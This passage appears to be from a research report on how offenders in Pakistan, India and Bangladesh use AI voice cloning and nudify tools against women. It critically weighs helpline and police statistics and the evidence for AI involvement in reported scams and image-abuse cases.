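# Gendered harms from AI voice and image tools where digital literacy and recourse are limited: the evidence from South Asia

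## The three harms and the setting

Generative AI tools can imitate a particular person's voice from a short recording, and they can alter an ordinary photograph so that the person in it appears naked, or in company she never kept. Offenders use both abilities to defraud, blackmail and shame people. Anyone can be a target, but the sexual fakes are nearly all of women. Cerise, Lentz and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Is Exacerbating Technology-Facilitated Violence Against Women and Girls*, a paper for the United Nations agency for women, give a figure of 99% for the share of pornographic deepfakes whose main subject is a woman. (A deepfake is a picture, video or recording that AI has made or altered so that it passes for real.)

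AI voice and image tools have arrived in South Asia during many women's first years online. The share of women there who use mobile internet rose from 17% in 2017 to 51% in 2025, according to *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026) by GSMA, the trade body of the world's mobile operators. Many of these women go online using somebody else's phone. Women who are targeted often have little reason to expect help from the police, a court or a platform.

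### What the harms are

A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular real person, and a voice-clone scam is a fraud that depends on one. In an invented example, Shazia, in Multan, gets a WhatsApp voice note from an unknown number. A voice that sounds like her brother's says he has knocked down a motorcyclist and needs 40,000 rupees for the hospital. She sends the money. An hour later her brother calls from his office, and he knows nothing about an accident.

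Synthetic intimate imagery means sexual or nude pictures or video of a real person that someone has made or altered with AI without that person's consent. One common way to make it is with an undressing or "nudify" tool, an app, website or chatbot that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. For example, a student in Dhaka might post a photograph of herself from her cousin's wedding, and a classmate might run it through such a tool and share the result in their year's group chat.

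A reputational attack is the use of real, edited or invented media to damage someone's standing with family, employer or community. In a hypothetical case, a woman in a Sri Lankan town announces that she will stand for the local council. Within a week, her in-laws have a fabricated picture of her sharing a hotel table with a man they do not know.

The definitions overlap because the scam is defined by its method, intimate imagery by the kind of picture, and the attack on reputation by its aim. The Dhaka student's fake nude could therefore fall under several headings. If the classmate threatens to release it unless she pays or meets him, that is sextortion, meaning blackmail with real or fake intimate pictures. An ex-boyfriend might post the same file for revenge, and if she were the council candidate, a rival might leak it as a smear. Organisations also draw the lines in different places.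 Cerise and colleagues group sextortion with scamming and impersonation but put image-based abuse in a separate group, so a blackmailer's fake nude fits both. Comparing two organisations' counts therefore requires first checking how each defines its categories.

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is a wider term for intimate pictures shared without the subject's consent, whether real or synthetic, though some counts include only real ones. Image-based abuse is broader still and covers any use of a person's picture to harm them, including a holiday photo with a nasty caption. Chayn, a non-profit that supports survivors of abuse, found in its interviews on Pakistan that such a picture can do grave damage where a family's honour depends on a woman's conduct.

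### How the tools work, and what they replaced

A voice-cloning system first learns to separate the words of a sentence from the sound of the speaker by training on many hours of speech from thousands of people. Given a sample of a new voice, it converts the sample into numbers that represent qualities such as pitch, timbre and accent. It can then speak any sentence the user types in that voice, and some systems can convert one person's live speech into another's voice. Speech synthesis used to need hours of studio recordings of the speaker it imitated, but current systems need between a few seconds and about a minute of clear speech, which a voice note or a wedding video can easily supply.

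An image generator trains on many captioned pictures and learns to turn random visual noise, step by step, into a picture that fits a description. To edit a photograph, it keeps some parts, such as the face and the background, and fills in the rest to match their light, skin tone and posture. One clear photograph is enough. The body in a fake nude is therefore a guess based on pictures of other people and reveals nothing about the woman's own body, but that does little to help her if her neighbours believe it is hers.

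Faked photographs are much older than AI, but AI tools have removed the need for skill, several hours of editing, and a second photograph with matching pose and lighting. Babar, writing on Pakistan, cites a 2023 estimate that a user could make a sixty-second pornographic video of anyone from one clear image of the face, for free, in under 25 minutes. That estimate is three years old, so it is better read as an upper limit on the effort needed today. In *From fake profiles to deepfake porn*, a representative of a Pakistani helpline told Dawn that a photo and a free app were enough to "manufacture a scandal". The change for voices was probably larger, because an amateur with patience could already doctor a photograph, but forging a particular voice took a gifted mimic.

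As a result, possible offenders now include classmates, cousins and former husbands with no technical ability. Who supplies the tools and what safeguards they have are separate questions.

### AI-made, edited or real

The media in these cases may be AI-made, manually edited, or real but given a false name or caption. Often neither the victim nor the police can tell which.

A woman who has never posed nude knows that a nude of her is fake, unless somebody hid a camera, but she can't tell how it was made. A blackmailer may never send her the picture, and it may not exist. Someone who loses money to a caller who sounded like her brother usually has no recording, only her memory of the voice. The police tend to receive a screenshot or a forwarded copy, which has lost any hidden data the original file carried. They can run detection software, but it only estimates whether AI made or altered a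 recording or picture.

Loose use of the word "deepfake" makes it harder to tell which cases involved AI. In September 2024 a video spread online of a woman hugging the chief minister of Balochistan, with a caption about shamelessness and Baloch culture. Posters identified her as Meena Majeed, a member of the provincial assembly. Digital Rights Monitor, a Pakistani news site, called it a "deepfake video" in its headline, but Majeed said the footage showed somebody else. If she was right, the posters only had to name the wrong woman, and no AI was needed. Official numbers are also unclear. The cybercrime wing of Pakistan's Federal Investigation Agency (FIA) registered nearly 11,000 complaints in 2023, and close to 1,200 of them concerned "deepfakes and NCII" (non-consensual intimate imagery). Dawn's *Deepfakes and the Pakistani Woman* gives these as a single figure, so readers can't tell how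 many involved AI.

The distinction may matter very little to a victim's neighbours. A student activist from Waziristan told Digital Rights Monitor that even if her family understood that a video was fake, "the wider community will not". The distinction matters a good deal for remedies, though, because a detector or a provenance label (a visible mark or hidden data saying that a file came from AI) can do nothing about a genuine photograph with a false caption.

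### Phones, reading and voice notes

The newest national figures on who has a phone come from surveys in 2025. Hussain (2026), in *Pakistan's mobile internet gender gap falls to 8%*, reports GSMA's figures for Pakistan, which come from face-to-face interviews between September and November. India's figures are in the Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation's *Results of Comprehensive Modular Survey* (2025). The Daily Star's *Half of Bangladeshis still offline despite rapid digital expansion* reports the figures from Bangladesh's national statistics bureau.

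| | Women who own a phone | Men who own a phone | Women online | Men online | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 68% | 93% | 53% | 58% | Hussain |
| India, rural | 48.4% | 80.7% | 57.6% | 72.1% | Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation |
| India, urban | 71.8% | 90.0% | 74.0% | 85.5% | Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation |
| Bangladesh | 53% | 63% | 46.3% | 51.2% | The Daily Star |

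The rows are not strictly comparable. The Pakistani row counts adults as online if they use mobile internet, while the Indian rows count people aged 15 and over who reported any internet use in the previous three months.

GSMA's estimate of how much less likely women in Pakistan are than men to be online fell from 25% to 8% in one year. Its previous edition, which Sarwar, Sajjad and Basit (2026) still quote in *Annual Report Digital Security Helpline*, had 58% of women owning a phone and 45% using mobile internet. GSMA interviewed around 1,000 adults in Pakistan, and if half of them were women, sampling error alone would make the 8% figure compatible with a true gap of anything from roughly zero to the high teens. Pakistan's telecoms regulator has also published a much wider gap, cited in Digital Rights Foundation's *When Care Work Goes Online* (2025), with 38% of women having regular internet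 access against 64% of men. The regulator's question is different from GSMA's, but not different enough to easily explain the discrepancy. Women have very likely been catching up, but it is less clear by how much.

For these harms, the gap between using a phone and owning one matters more. In rural India, 76.3% of women had used a mobile phone in the previous three months, 28 percentage points more than owned one. For rural men the difference was about nine points. The ministry counts a shared phone as belonging to whoever uses it most, so women who use a phone without owning one are mostly using one that someone else uses more. Among Pakistanis who use mobile internet, 28% of women have no internet-enabled phone of their own, compared with 4% of men. Only 48% of these women go online every day, compared with 94% of the female users who have their own.

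A woman who owns her phone may not have private use of it either. In workshops with women in Pakistan, *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) found that some participants shared a device, most often with their mothers, and that others had phones whose password the whole family knew. One kept an "app lock" on a few apps of a shared phone. A relative may therefore see a fake picture, a blackmailer's message or a helpline's reply before the woman herself does.

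Limited literacy is a further obstacle, since scam warnings, privacy settings and report forms are mostly text. In Pakistan, 73% of men and 54% of women were literate in 2024–25, according to FAFEN's *PSLM*, a digest of the national living-standards survey. State of Children's *Literacy Rate Improves by 2pc, But education spending falls in 2025*, citing the government's economic survey, puts the figure for rural women at 44%. Hussain reports that among Pakistani women already using mobile internet, 31% said reading and writing difficulties kept them from using it more, and 38% said scams or fraud did.

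People who find typing hard can send a voice note instead, but it is unclear how many do. *Writing Across the World's Languages* (2019), a paper on Google's phone keyboard, suggests from anecdotal evidence that the habit might be very common in low-literacy communities, including those in India. More recent evidence is also anecdotal. Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani non-profit, mentions paediatricians who consult by voice note and, in *From Baithak to Broadcast*, village news that travels between districts the same way. WhatsApp, which carries voice notes, is widely used. *WhatsApp and Women's Livelihoods* (Donner, Dean and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 7,000 adults in India, Pakistan, Kenya and Nigeria and found the app on the phones of 94% of mobile internet users. If the anecdotes are right, voice notes matter to voice cloning in two ways. They leave samples of a person's speech on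 other people's phones, and they make it ordinary to receive a recorded plea from a relative.

### Where a victim can turn

Recourse means the ways a victim can get content removed, money back, protection, or punishment of the offender. Victims in Pakistan often turn first to a helpline. Digital Rights Foundation has run one since 2016. Its staff advise callers on securing their accounts, refer them to lawyers who work for free, and send removal requests to platforms through "trusted partner" channels, which the companies reserve for selected organisations. About nine in ten of the new cases in 2025 came by landline, on weekdays between nine and five. Sarwar and colleagues note that the chat and email services reach people who lack the privacy for a call.

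A victim can also report a post to the platform herself. This helps much more with a public post on TikTok or Facebook than with a picture forwarded between WhatsApp chats, because WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end and cannot search private chats for copies.

The police route in Pakistan now runs through the National Cyber Crime Investigation Agency (NCCIA). According to Sarwar and colleagues, its online portal frequently gives no response, and when it does, the complainant has to verify her complaint in person at an office. The agency has offices in 15 cities, and only about half of the harassment cases that reached the helpline in 2025 came from those cities. A woman who goes to the authorities without a man from her household also risks retaliation at home, which may include losing her phone. Courts are even harder to reach. In a year with 3,012 new cases, the helpline's legal team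 assisted 68 survivors and made 30 visits to courts and NCCIA offices combined. Those numbers reflect one organisation's capacity, and some callers will have gone to court without its help.

In one case from the same report, a divorced woman of 41 in Lahore found that her former partner was posting her pictures and telephone number on TikTok with defamatory captions. He threatened worse unless she married him. Nothing in her account involved AI. She begged him to stop. Her brother, who had heard of the helpline, called it for her, and the staff guided them through the NCCIA complaint. The agency registered the case, but the man kept posting from other accounts, and removals came only after repeated follow-ups.

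Fraud victims face a different problem because they need to act quickly. A senior officer in Delhi's cybercrime police told Kapoor (2024), in *Why online scams are on the rise in India*, that his unit often retrieves stolen money because transfers leave a digital trail, but that recovery becomes far harder once the money leaves the country. He added that many victims never report, out of shame or because they do not know the procedure. He was talking about online scams in general and did not mention cloned voices.

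This report calls a setting low-trust when victims expect that police, courts or platforms will not help or will make matters worse. That expectation can be well founded. In a case that Chayn recorded, a woman's husband's brothers reached the police station before she did, with a phone full of her photographs, and the officers refused her complaint. The FIA's cybercrime unit then told her, "Unless there is something very openly sexual, we cannot do anything."

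This silence affects what researchers can learn about all three harms. Helpline and police records count only the people who came forward. Journalists have documented single incidents in enough detail to show how an attack unfolds, but not how often attacks happen. Interviews and workshops reach small numbers of the women who never complained. Surveys reach many more people but rely on respondents to recognise a fake and admit to it. Other researchers study the means of attack and defence rather than the victims: what the tools allow users to make, how well detectors work on South Asian languages and faces, whether training or warnings help people to catch a fake, and how quickly platforms act on a report. Statutes and court records show what the law offers people who manage to use it.

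## Complaint records from helplines and police

Digital Rights Foundation's (DRF) helpline in Pakistan took 3,012 new cases in 2025, and its staff labelled 32, about 1%, as involving generative AI or a deepfake. Meri Trustline, a helpline in India, has found AI-altered pictures in roughly 10% of its cases. The two helplines take different kinds of complaint and sort them differently, and most of the gap goes away when similar cases are compared. AI therefore probably does not play a ten times larger part in online abuse in India than in Pakistan.

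### What the Pakistani helpline counted

DRF's staff can put several labels on one case. Sarwar and colleagues, who compiled the helpline's annual report, give a total for every label and a gender split for twelve. These are the labels most relevant to the three harms, with hacking and threats for comparison.

| Label (2025) | All cases | Women and trans women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
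| Financial fraud | 672 | 203 | 469 | 30% |
| Hacking | 600 | 317 | 281 | 53% |
| Threats | 402 | 343 | 54 | 86% |
| Image-based abuse | 361 | 295 | 60 | 83% |
| Sextortion | 293 | 260 | 33 | 89% |
| NCII | 150 | 129 | 20 | 87% |
| Generative AI or deepfake | 32 | 30 | 2 | 94% |

Women and trans women accounted for 57% of the whole caseload, so the skew in the picture-related rows is much bigger than the skew in who calls. The gender columns add up to the total in the AI row, but not in every row. They fall six short for image-based abuse and come to six too many for defamation, which is not in the table, so the counts are probably right to within a few cases.

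The 32 cases labelled as generative AI probably undercount those in which somebody used AI. DRF's definition of image-based abuse covers using, making, sharing or editing a person's images without consent. Staff could therefore class a fake nude as image-based abuse, NCII, generative AI, or all three, and Sarwar and colleagues do not explain how staff choose. The paper describes the AI cases as those "explicitly involving" the technology, which suggests that staff class a doctored picture of unknown origin as image-based abuse. If one in ten of the 361 image-based cases involved AI that staff had not labelled, the AI count would more than double, from 32 to 68.

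Financial fraud was the most common label, applied to 37% of the men's cases and 12% of the women's. Men brought 70% of the fraud cases. Men in Pakistan are more likely to own a phone, and probably more likely to control the account the money is taken from, so scammers may reach them more often. Some women who lose household money may also tell nobody.

None of this says anything about voice clones, because the helpline has no label for them. DRF lists AI-made audio among the threats on which its staff advise callers, but a victim who heard a copy of her brother's voice and a victim who believed a fake bank officer would both go under "financial fraud". The 672 can't stand in for voice-clone scams either, since impersonation works perfectly well without a clone. Sarwar and colleagues mention Nikhat Shakeel, a parliamentary secretary, as a victim of the common scam in which somebody takes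 over a WhatsApp account and asks the owner's contacts for money. People close to her lost 1.5 million rupees. Nothing in DRF's account of the case involves a cloned voice. (The case did not come to the helpline.)

### One in a hundred or one in ten

The RATI Foundation, a Mumbai non-profit, runs the helpline Meri Trustline. In November 2025 it published *Make it Real*, a study of AI in the helpline's cases, with Tattle, an Indian civic-technology group. StopVAW's *India*, a news item on a women's rights website, covers the study and reports that roughly 10% of the helpline's cases involve AI-manipulated images. DESIblitz, a British Asian magazine, gives the same figure in its coverage and adds that the count includes altered pictures that are not explicit but still carry stigma in conservative communities.

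The two helplines differ most in what people call them about. Meri Trustline is for online sexual abuse, cyberbullying and private pictures shared without consent, according to Aarambh India's *Meri Trustline*, a page on an Indian child-protection site. People would have little reason to call it about hacking or fraud, which are the two largest categories at DRF. DRF also takes general inquiries (265 in 2025) and, when staff have time, a few domestic and workplace complaints, so its total depends partly on how busy staff are.

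The 1.1% and 10% figures have different denominators. DRF's 32 AI cases make up a larger share when the denominator is narrowed to something more like Trustline's intake.

| Compared with | Number | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| All new cases | 3,012 | 1.1% |
| Image-based abuse, NCII, AI and sextortion labels, added up | 836 | 3.8% |
| Image-based abuse, NCII and AI labels, added up | 543 | 5.9% |
| Image-based abuse, NCII and AI cases, if the labels overlap completely | 361 | 8.9% |

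The last two rows rely on a sum of labels, 543 (361 + 150 + 32), which counts a case twice if it carries two of them. If no case carried more than one of the three labels, AI would account for 5.9% of cases. If every NCII case and every AI case also carried the image-based abuse label, there would be only 361 separate cases, and the AI share would be 8.9%. The true share lies between these figures. It is likely somewhat higher than 5.9%, because overlap is common in the caseload as a whole. The labels in DRF's charts add up to 4,555 for 3,012 cases, or about one and a half per case.

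Including sextortion in the denominator is a judgement call. There is a decent argument for it, since Trustline would surely take such a case, and it lowers the bottom of the range to 3.8%. Either way, the tenfold gap shrinks to a factor of about 1 to 2.5.

(Denominators trip up DRF too. Sarwar and colleagues write that 25.8% of all calls were follow-ups. There were 776 follow-ups and 3,012 new cases, which makes follow-ups 20.5% of all contacts. The 25.8% is what one gets by dividing the follow-ups by the new cases alone.)

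### What else separates the two helplines

The rest of the gap could come from how each organisation defines an AI case. Tattle counts "some form of AI-generated or AI-enhanced imagery", which could include a cut-and-paste image later smoothed with an AI filter. DRF's "explicitly involving" sounds narrower. In an early draft of its announcement, Tattle also described the study as covering both AI-made content and threats to make deepfakes. If Trustline's counsellors counted threats, some of the AI cases would involve no AI image.

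A counsellor looking at a screenshot probably decides whether a picture is AI-made. In one draft, Tattle wrote that most of the manipulated cases "appear to contain" some AI manipulation, which is consistent with a judgement by eye. Staff at DRF sometimes have even less to go on. A third of their cases come from WhatsApp, where a sender can set a picture to vanish after one viewing, and Sarwar and colleagues say this leaves victims without evidence. A counsellor who has only the caller's description may well record the case as "image-based abuse". Two equally careful teams could easily differ by a factor of two in how many pictures they classify as AI-made from the same set.

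The two helplines also have different callers. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images, describes Trustline as a helpline supporting children. Young people can reach it by WhatsApp, email and X as well as by phone. At DRF, only 159 of the 3,012 cases involved minors, about half the callers were between 18 and 30, and nine in ten cases came through the landline. If schoolboys are more likely than former husbands to use undressing tools, Trustline's younger caseload would include more AI cases for that reason alone. I think this is plausible, but I can't confirm it because neither helpline publishes its AI cases by age.

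Tattle makes another claim that the Pakistani data might have tested. It states that in most cases of AI-made sexual content the perpetrator and the target had no prior connection, and infers that abusers turn to AI because they have no access to the victim's private pictures. This would be an important finding, because it would mean that AI has exposed women to abuse by a new set of people. But Tattle's public drafts of its announcement show that the claim changed twice. Tattle first wrote that the abuse came "often at the hands of acquaintances", then that perpetrator and target "were not close in the physical world", and only in the latest version that they had no prior connection. The second wording could cover a classmate or a neighbour's son, whom the latest version excludes.

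Victims often face an anonymous account that could belong to a stranger or a relative, so a helpline may not be able to tell who is responsible. DRF's figures don't settle this, because they put "strangers / unknown" in a single category (386 cases, compared with 253 for former husbands and partners and 56 for relatives) and do not separate out the AI cases.

### The misquoted 92%

According to Tattle, 92% of the AI cases at the Meri Trustline helpline targeted women. NWMI, a network of women journalists in India, misreported this as 92% of the women who report deepfake abuse being ordinary women rather than celebrities. The mistake is understandable, because Tattle's announcement opens by contrasting the celebrities in the headlines with the ordinary people who call the helpline. The share of callers who aren't celebrities would reveal little anyway, since film stars have lawyers and publicists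 and presumably don't call the helpline.

The same announcement reports that women were the targets in 72% of the cases that involved digitally manipulated content of any kind. This does not mean that 72% of the helpline's cases involve AI or altered images. AI reportedly appears in about 10% of Trustline's cases and, according to Tattle, in most of the manipulated ones, so manipulated content of all kinds should make up less than 20% of the caseload.

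If the 72% covers all manipulated pictures, both AI-made and hand-edited, and exactly half of them involved AI, then women were the targets in only 52% of the hand-edited half, compared with 92% of the AI half. If AI's share was larger than half, the figure for hand-edited pictures would be lower still, at about 25% if AI's share was 70%. The skew towards women would then come almost entirely from the AI cases, and people using ordinary editing software would have targeted men about as often as women, or more often. This rests on one reading of a single sentence, and Tattle's announcement gives percentages without case numbers, so it needs following up before it can be treated as a finding.

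DRF's AI cases are 94% female and its image-based abuse cases 83%, but with only 32 AI cases the difference could be due to chance. There would be about a one in fourteen chance of seeing 30 or more female cases out of 32 even if the true share among AI cases were also 83%. At both helplines, nearly all the people who report AI abuse are women.

### A rise that did not happen

The number of cases at DRF's helpline fell from 2024 to 2025. ProPakistani's *Pakistan's Online Harassment Problem Is Getting Worse* (May 2026) incorrectly reported a 48% increase, from 2,029 to 3,012.

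The article drew on a DRF study of 5,041 new cases from May 2024 to December 2025, a period that Dawn reported on the same day. Subtracting the 3,012 cases from 2025 leaves 2,029 for the last eight months of 2024. Digital Rights Foundation's press release *Over 20,000 cases of Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence (TFGBV)* (2025) puts the count for all of 2024 at 3,171 and the total since the helpline opened at 20,020 complaints. Adding 3,012 to that total gives 23,032, exactly the total that Sarwar and colleagues report a year later, so the two annual figures belong to the same series.

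The correct comparison is therefore 3,171 against 3,012, a fall of 5%. The helpline's monthly average barely changed, from about 254 new cases between May and December 2024 to 251 in 2025.

ProPakistani's article reports 514 "image based abuse and deepfake related incidents" among women and trans women. The figure covers twenty months and is not a count of deepfakes alone. In 2025, the only year with a separate count, 30 of the women's cases were labelled as AI, compared with 295 labelled as image-based abuse.

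Other coverage contained smaller errors. Harassment cases fell 6%, from 2,741 to 2,586, but Dawn reported in April 2026 that DRF had warned of a "sharp rise" in cyber harassment, particularly involving minors. Cases involving minors did rise, from 124 to 159, after a 51% jump the year before.

Even that increase is hard to interpret. DRF runs digital-safety sessions in schools, and Sarwar and colleagues describe a programme that reached 2,857 pupils at 16 government schools in Lahore, and talks to another 354 students around the country. Teenagers who have just met the helpline's staff are more likely to call it. Some of the 35 extra cases could be a result of this outreach, and some could be chance, since the numbers are small.

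The clearest real increase came in 2024, when the count rose by more than a quarter from the nearly 2,500 cases that Dawn's *Report notes use of AI for violence against women* (2024) gives for 2023. The count then levelled off, but abuse may have kept growing. A helpline with a handful of staff working weekday office hours can take only so many calls, and once it is near that limit, its case count mostly measures its capacity.

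### Whether AI cases really fell

Sarwar and colleagues report that cases explicitly involving generative AI or deepfakes fell in 2025, but they do not give the 2024 number. They warn that the fall does not necessarily mean the harm is shrinking. They suggest that fewer private individuals may have come forward while AI imagery spreads in other ways. During the floods of September 2025, for example, DRF found sexualised AI pictures of women as distressed flood victims. Such pictures may not show a real woman, in which case there is nobody to complain.

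The warning seems right, as a fall could have several ordinary explanations. One is chance, since a count of around 32 will typically vary by five or six from one year to the next, and occasionally by more than ten, when nothing has changed. Another is the general election Pakistan held in February 2024. DRF and Dawn both reported AI-made images of women in public life around that time, and there was no general election in 2025. Staff may also fail to recognise more fakes as the tools improve, which would lower the number of AI cases recorded.

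These reasons to distrust the fall don't show that there was a rise. When DRF released the report, its executive director, Nighat Dad, told reporters that "AI is scaling harm at speed", according to Dawn. That may well be true, but DRF's complaint numbers are not evidence for it.

### Official figures

Police records are further from the event than helpline records, and a case can drop out at more steps along the way, which limits their use as a check on helpline numbers. In India a victim can file a complaint on the national cybercrime portal, and the National Crime Records Bureau separately compiles the cases that police forces register. Complaints that the police never register do not reach the bureau's tables, so the portal and bureau figures measure different things, and neither is a count of AI abuse.

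Figures from the portal also reach the public second-hand, often without clear dates. MediaNews4U's *62% of deepfake abuse cases involving women go unreported due to stigma* (2026) reports a claim by pi-labs, a company that sells deepfake detection, that Indian cybercrime complaints involving women rose from around 50,000 in 2024 to nearly 80,000 "by 2026". The article appeared on 10 March 2026, so the 80,000 can't be a full-year count for 2026. It may be the 2025 total or a running total. More importantly, although the article is about deepfakes, the figure covers all types of cybercrime, including card fraud and hacked accounts, and doesn't show how many complaints involved deepfakes. pi-labs also has an obvious interest in linking the two.

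Pakistan's official complaints overlap with DRF's, so adding the two together would count some cases twice. DRF referred 79% of its 2025 harassment cases, a little over 2,000, to the national cybercrime agency, but many of those callers probably never filed a complaint there. Of 39 helpline users DRF polled, 15 said they had chosen to pursue legal action and 18 said they had not. The sample is tiny and includes many journalists and activists, who are presumably more willing than most to deal with officials, so the share of ordinary callers who went to the police may be lower.

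Police could count voice-clone cases only if officers taking fraud complaints asked what the caller sounded like and the complaint form had a field for the answer.

### Who never calls

Everyone in these records knew that a helpline existed, had a way to contact it and decided that it was worth the risk. Sarwar and colleagues found that 75% of callers had heard of the helpline through social media. The records therefore leave out women who use a brother's phone for voice notes and little else, even though they are the main subject of this report.

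Regional differences give a rough idea of how much abuse goes unreported. Punjab has a little over half of Pakistan's population and produced 69.5% of the helpline's cases. Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, the north-western province, has about a sixth of the population and produced 137 cases, or under 5%. Punjab's rate per head is about five times as high, but women in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa are very unlikely to suffer only a fifth as much online abuse. Lower internet use will explain some of the difference, and a good part of it must come from women not reporting abuse. Sarwar and colleagues similarly attribute the low numbers from Balochistan, Azad Kashmir and Gilgit-Baltistan to poor access, limited awareness of the helpline, and cultural constraints.

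Calls to DRF reflect strong pressure on victims to keep quiet. Most women who call ask for strict confidentiality and no family involvement. In about one case in six, someone else calls because the victim is too frightened or has no safe way to do so. According to ProPakistani, DRF uses the term "evidence paradox" for the wider problem that the most severe harassment tends to leave the fewest public traces, because it drives victims offline.

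Victims of AI fakes probably report at a different rate from other victims, which would distort the share of recorded cases that involve AI, but it isn't obvious in which direction. A woman with a fake nude has done nothing that her family could blame her for, so she may find it easier to call than a woman who once sent a real picture to a boyfriend. If she were twice as likely to call, AI's share of the records would be nearly double its true share. But she may expect nobody to believe that the picture is fake, or may never learn that it exists because it circulates in a group chat of men she doesn't know. In that case the records would understate AI's share.

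Pi-labs claims that 62% of deepfake abuse cases involving women go unreported. Complaint records alone cannot produce this figure because they leave out people who never complained. It would have to come from a survey of the public, and its accuracy would depend on whom the company asked and whether they would disclose abuse they had not reported.

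## Individual incidents reported in detail

Journalists, police and fact-checkers have described a few attacks in detail, from the first photograph or phone call to the attempts to get help. These accounts prove that people can be harmed this way, but they don't show how common it is, because editors mostly cover what is new or strange. The best-reported voice scam in India made the news as the first in its state, and later ones may get no coverage.

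The evidence that AI was used is much stronger in some of these cases than in others. The grades below depend on who says AI was involved and what evidence they had.

| Incident | Who says AI was used, and why | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Fake videos of Bangladeshi politicians and an activist | Fact-checkers, who found the original clips | Very well |
| "Babydoll Archi" persona, Assam | Police, from platform records and the suspect's statements | Well, but untested in court |
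| Loan-app blackmail, Assam | A helpline and reporters, from the victim's account | Moderately |
| Play-school owner, Indore | Police, from how the voice sounded | Weakly |
| Blackmailed student, Faridabad | His family | Weakly |
| Elderly man, Indore | One newspaper | Very weakly |
| Killing in Kohistan | Nobody | Not at all |

### A cousin's voice in Indore

On the night of 6 January 2026, a woman who runs a small play school in Indore, in central India, was having dinner with her husband and teenage daughter when she got a call from an unfamiliar number that looked very like her cousin's. She told reporters that the caller sounded exactly like her cousin, a police employee in another state, though she had last spoken to him about two years earlier.

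The caller told the woman that a close friend was in a private hospital in Indore and needed urgent heart surgery. He said he couldn't pay the hospital directly, so he would send her the money in parts and she should forward it to the doctor using QR codes on her phone. Text messages then arrived saying that her account had received the money. One of the codes was in the name "Hema", which is also the name of a doctor at that hospital. The woman's daughter, who was more used to digital payments, made four transfers totalling ₹97,500 (about $1,080). The call lasted five minutes, according to The New Indian Express' *Madhya Pradesh’s first AI voice-cloning fraud reported in Indore* (2026).

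When the school's owner checked her bank account after the call, no money had come in. She had lost her savings, along with money for her teachers' salaries and the repayments on a loan for the school. The day after the call, her cousin told her he had not called her. Free Press Journal's *Indore Cyber Crime* (2026) reported two days after the call that the credit alerts were fake.

The owner thought she was passing on her cousin's money, so the favour seemed to cost her nothing, and she had less reason to hesitate than if he had asked for a loan. The voice got her to listen, and the fake alerts and the doctor's name probably did much to convince her. Her daughter's skill with payment apps only made the transfers quicker. It would have helped to know that anyone can send a text that looks like a bank alert, and that only the balance shows whether money has arrived.

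Rajesh Dandotiya, a senior officer in the Indore police, said that fraudsters in such cases research the target and her close contacts, obtain voice samples and copy the voice with AI tools. His description was general, since the police had registered the case against unknown persons. The owner's husband remembered that a stranger had called about three months earlier to ask about the play school and hung up when he intervened. The call may have been reconnaissance, or a parent's enquiry cut short by a bad connection.

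No published forensic test confirms that the voice was cloned. Dandotiya, quoted in NDTV's *Scamsters Use AI To Clone Cousin's Voice*, said "the voice was exactly like her cousin's", which he took as a strong sign of AI. But the evidence for the likeness is one person's memory of a short, alarming phone call, compared with a voice she had not heard for two years. None of the reporters mentions a recording. A clone is plausible because the callers had clearly prepared, but the same preparation would have helped a human mimic. NDTV nonetheless stated as fact that AI had generated the voice. *Incident 1339*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms from AI, more cautiously calls the voice "purportedly AI-cloned".

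Police in Kerala were more cautious about a similar scam in 2023. A 72-year-old retired man in Kozhikode got a text, a voice call and then a video call from someone who looked and sounded like a colleague he had known for 40 years. The video call dropped after 30 seconds, and he sent ₹40,000 for a relative's operation. A senior cybercrime officer told Newschecker, an Indian fact-checking site, that the gang seemed to have used free or cheap software for the face and could have altered the voice with an ordinary audio editor. Several of the man's former colleagues had similar calls at around the same time. Two of them talked to the impostor for almost half an hour, then made excuses and paid nothing.

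The owner in Indore reported the fraud to her local police station the day after the call. Her chances of getting the money back were poor. NDTV reports that people in Madhya Pradesh, her state, lost more than ₹10.5 billion to cyber fraud between May 2021 and July 2025. The authorities temporarily froze about a tenth of that sum in suspects' accounts, but victims got back only 0.18% of their losses. Kapoor's source in the Delhi police was much more hopeful and said his unit often retrieves stolen money.

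### Voice cases where the AI label is doubtful

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1566* (2026) describes a second voice scam from the same city. An Indore resident sent callers about ₹183,000 (roughly $2,000) after hearing what he thought was his brother-in-law in Sydney, who supposedly faced prison over an expired visa. He discovered the scam when he contacted his real brother-in-law. The police froze the accounts that had received the money.

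The entry calls the voice "purportedly AI-generated" and relies on a single newspaper story. Free Press Journal's *Indore News* (2025) describes what is almost certainly the same case, with the same sum, city and month and a brother-in-law in Australia. It adds that the victim was 82 and that the caller had asked for ₹200,000. The local police chief told the paper that the voice was "similar" to the relative's, and the article does not mention AI. The case could therefore be classed as an AI voice scam or an ordinary impersonation, depending on which newspaper report is used.

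A much larger fraud in Mumbai shows that a case can be labelled as AI fraud without supporting evidence. In June 2026 an employee of a private company made 63 transfers, worth more than ₹104 million, on the orders of someone posing as its executive director. According to the police account in Business Today's *63 transactions, ₹10 crore gone* (2026), the impostor said he was in a meeting and could not take calls, then sent his instructions by WhatsApp with the director's photograph as his profile picture. The Logical Indian reports what appears to be the same fraud but says the gang cloned the managing director's voice, which would have been unnecessary if the impostor avoided calls.

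Police have better evidence of AI voice tools in cases where nobody copied a real person's voice. In Thane district, near Mumbai, a woman posed as a man on the phone and got about ₹660,000 out of a female neighbour, who never met the caller. According to Outlook India, she told police under questioning that she had changed her voice with AI. In Punjab, police arrested three brothers in March 2026 over a scheme that used voice-changing software to pose as women, mainly to win the trust of other women who might never have answered a strange man's messages. The brothers then threatened to circulate AI-made sexual videos of the women, according to Rediff's *How Punjab Police Uncovered a Cyber Fraud Ring Preying on Women* (2026). One victim lost ₹310,000 between 2023 and 2025 while living in Canada, and her father eventually made the complaint.

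### The woman behind "Babydoll Archi"

In 2025 an Instagram account called Babydoll Archi, which seemed to belong to a glamorous young woman from Assam, in north-eastern India, reached 1.4 million followers. The woman was fictional, but her face was that of a homemaker in the city of Dibrugarh who had no social media accounts. Police say the homemaker's former boyfriend, a mechanical engineer, built the persona from photographs of her.

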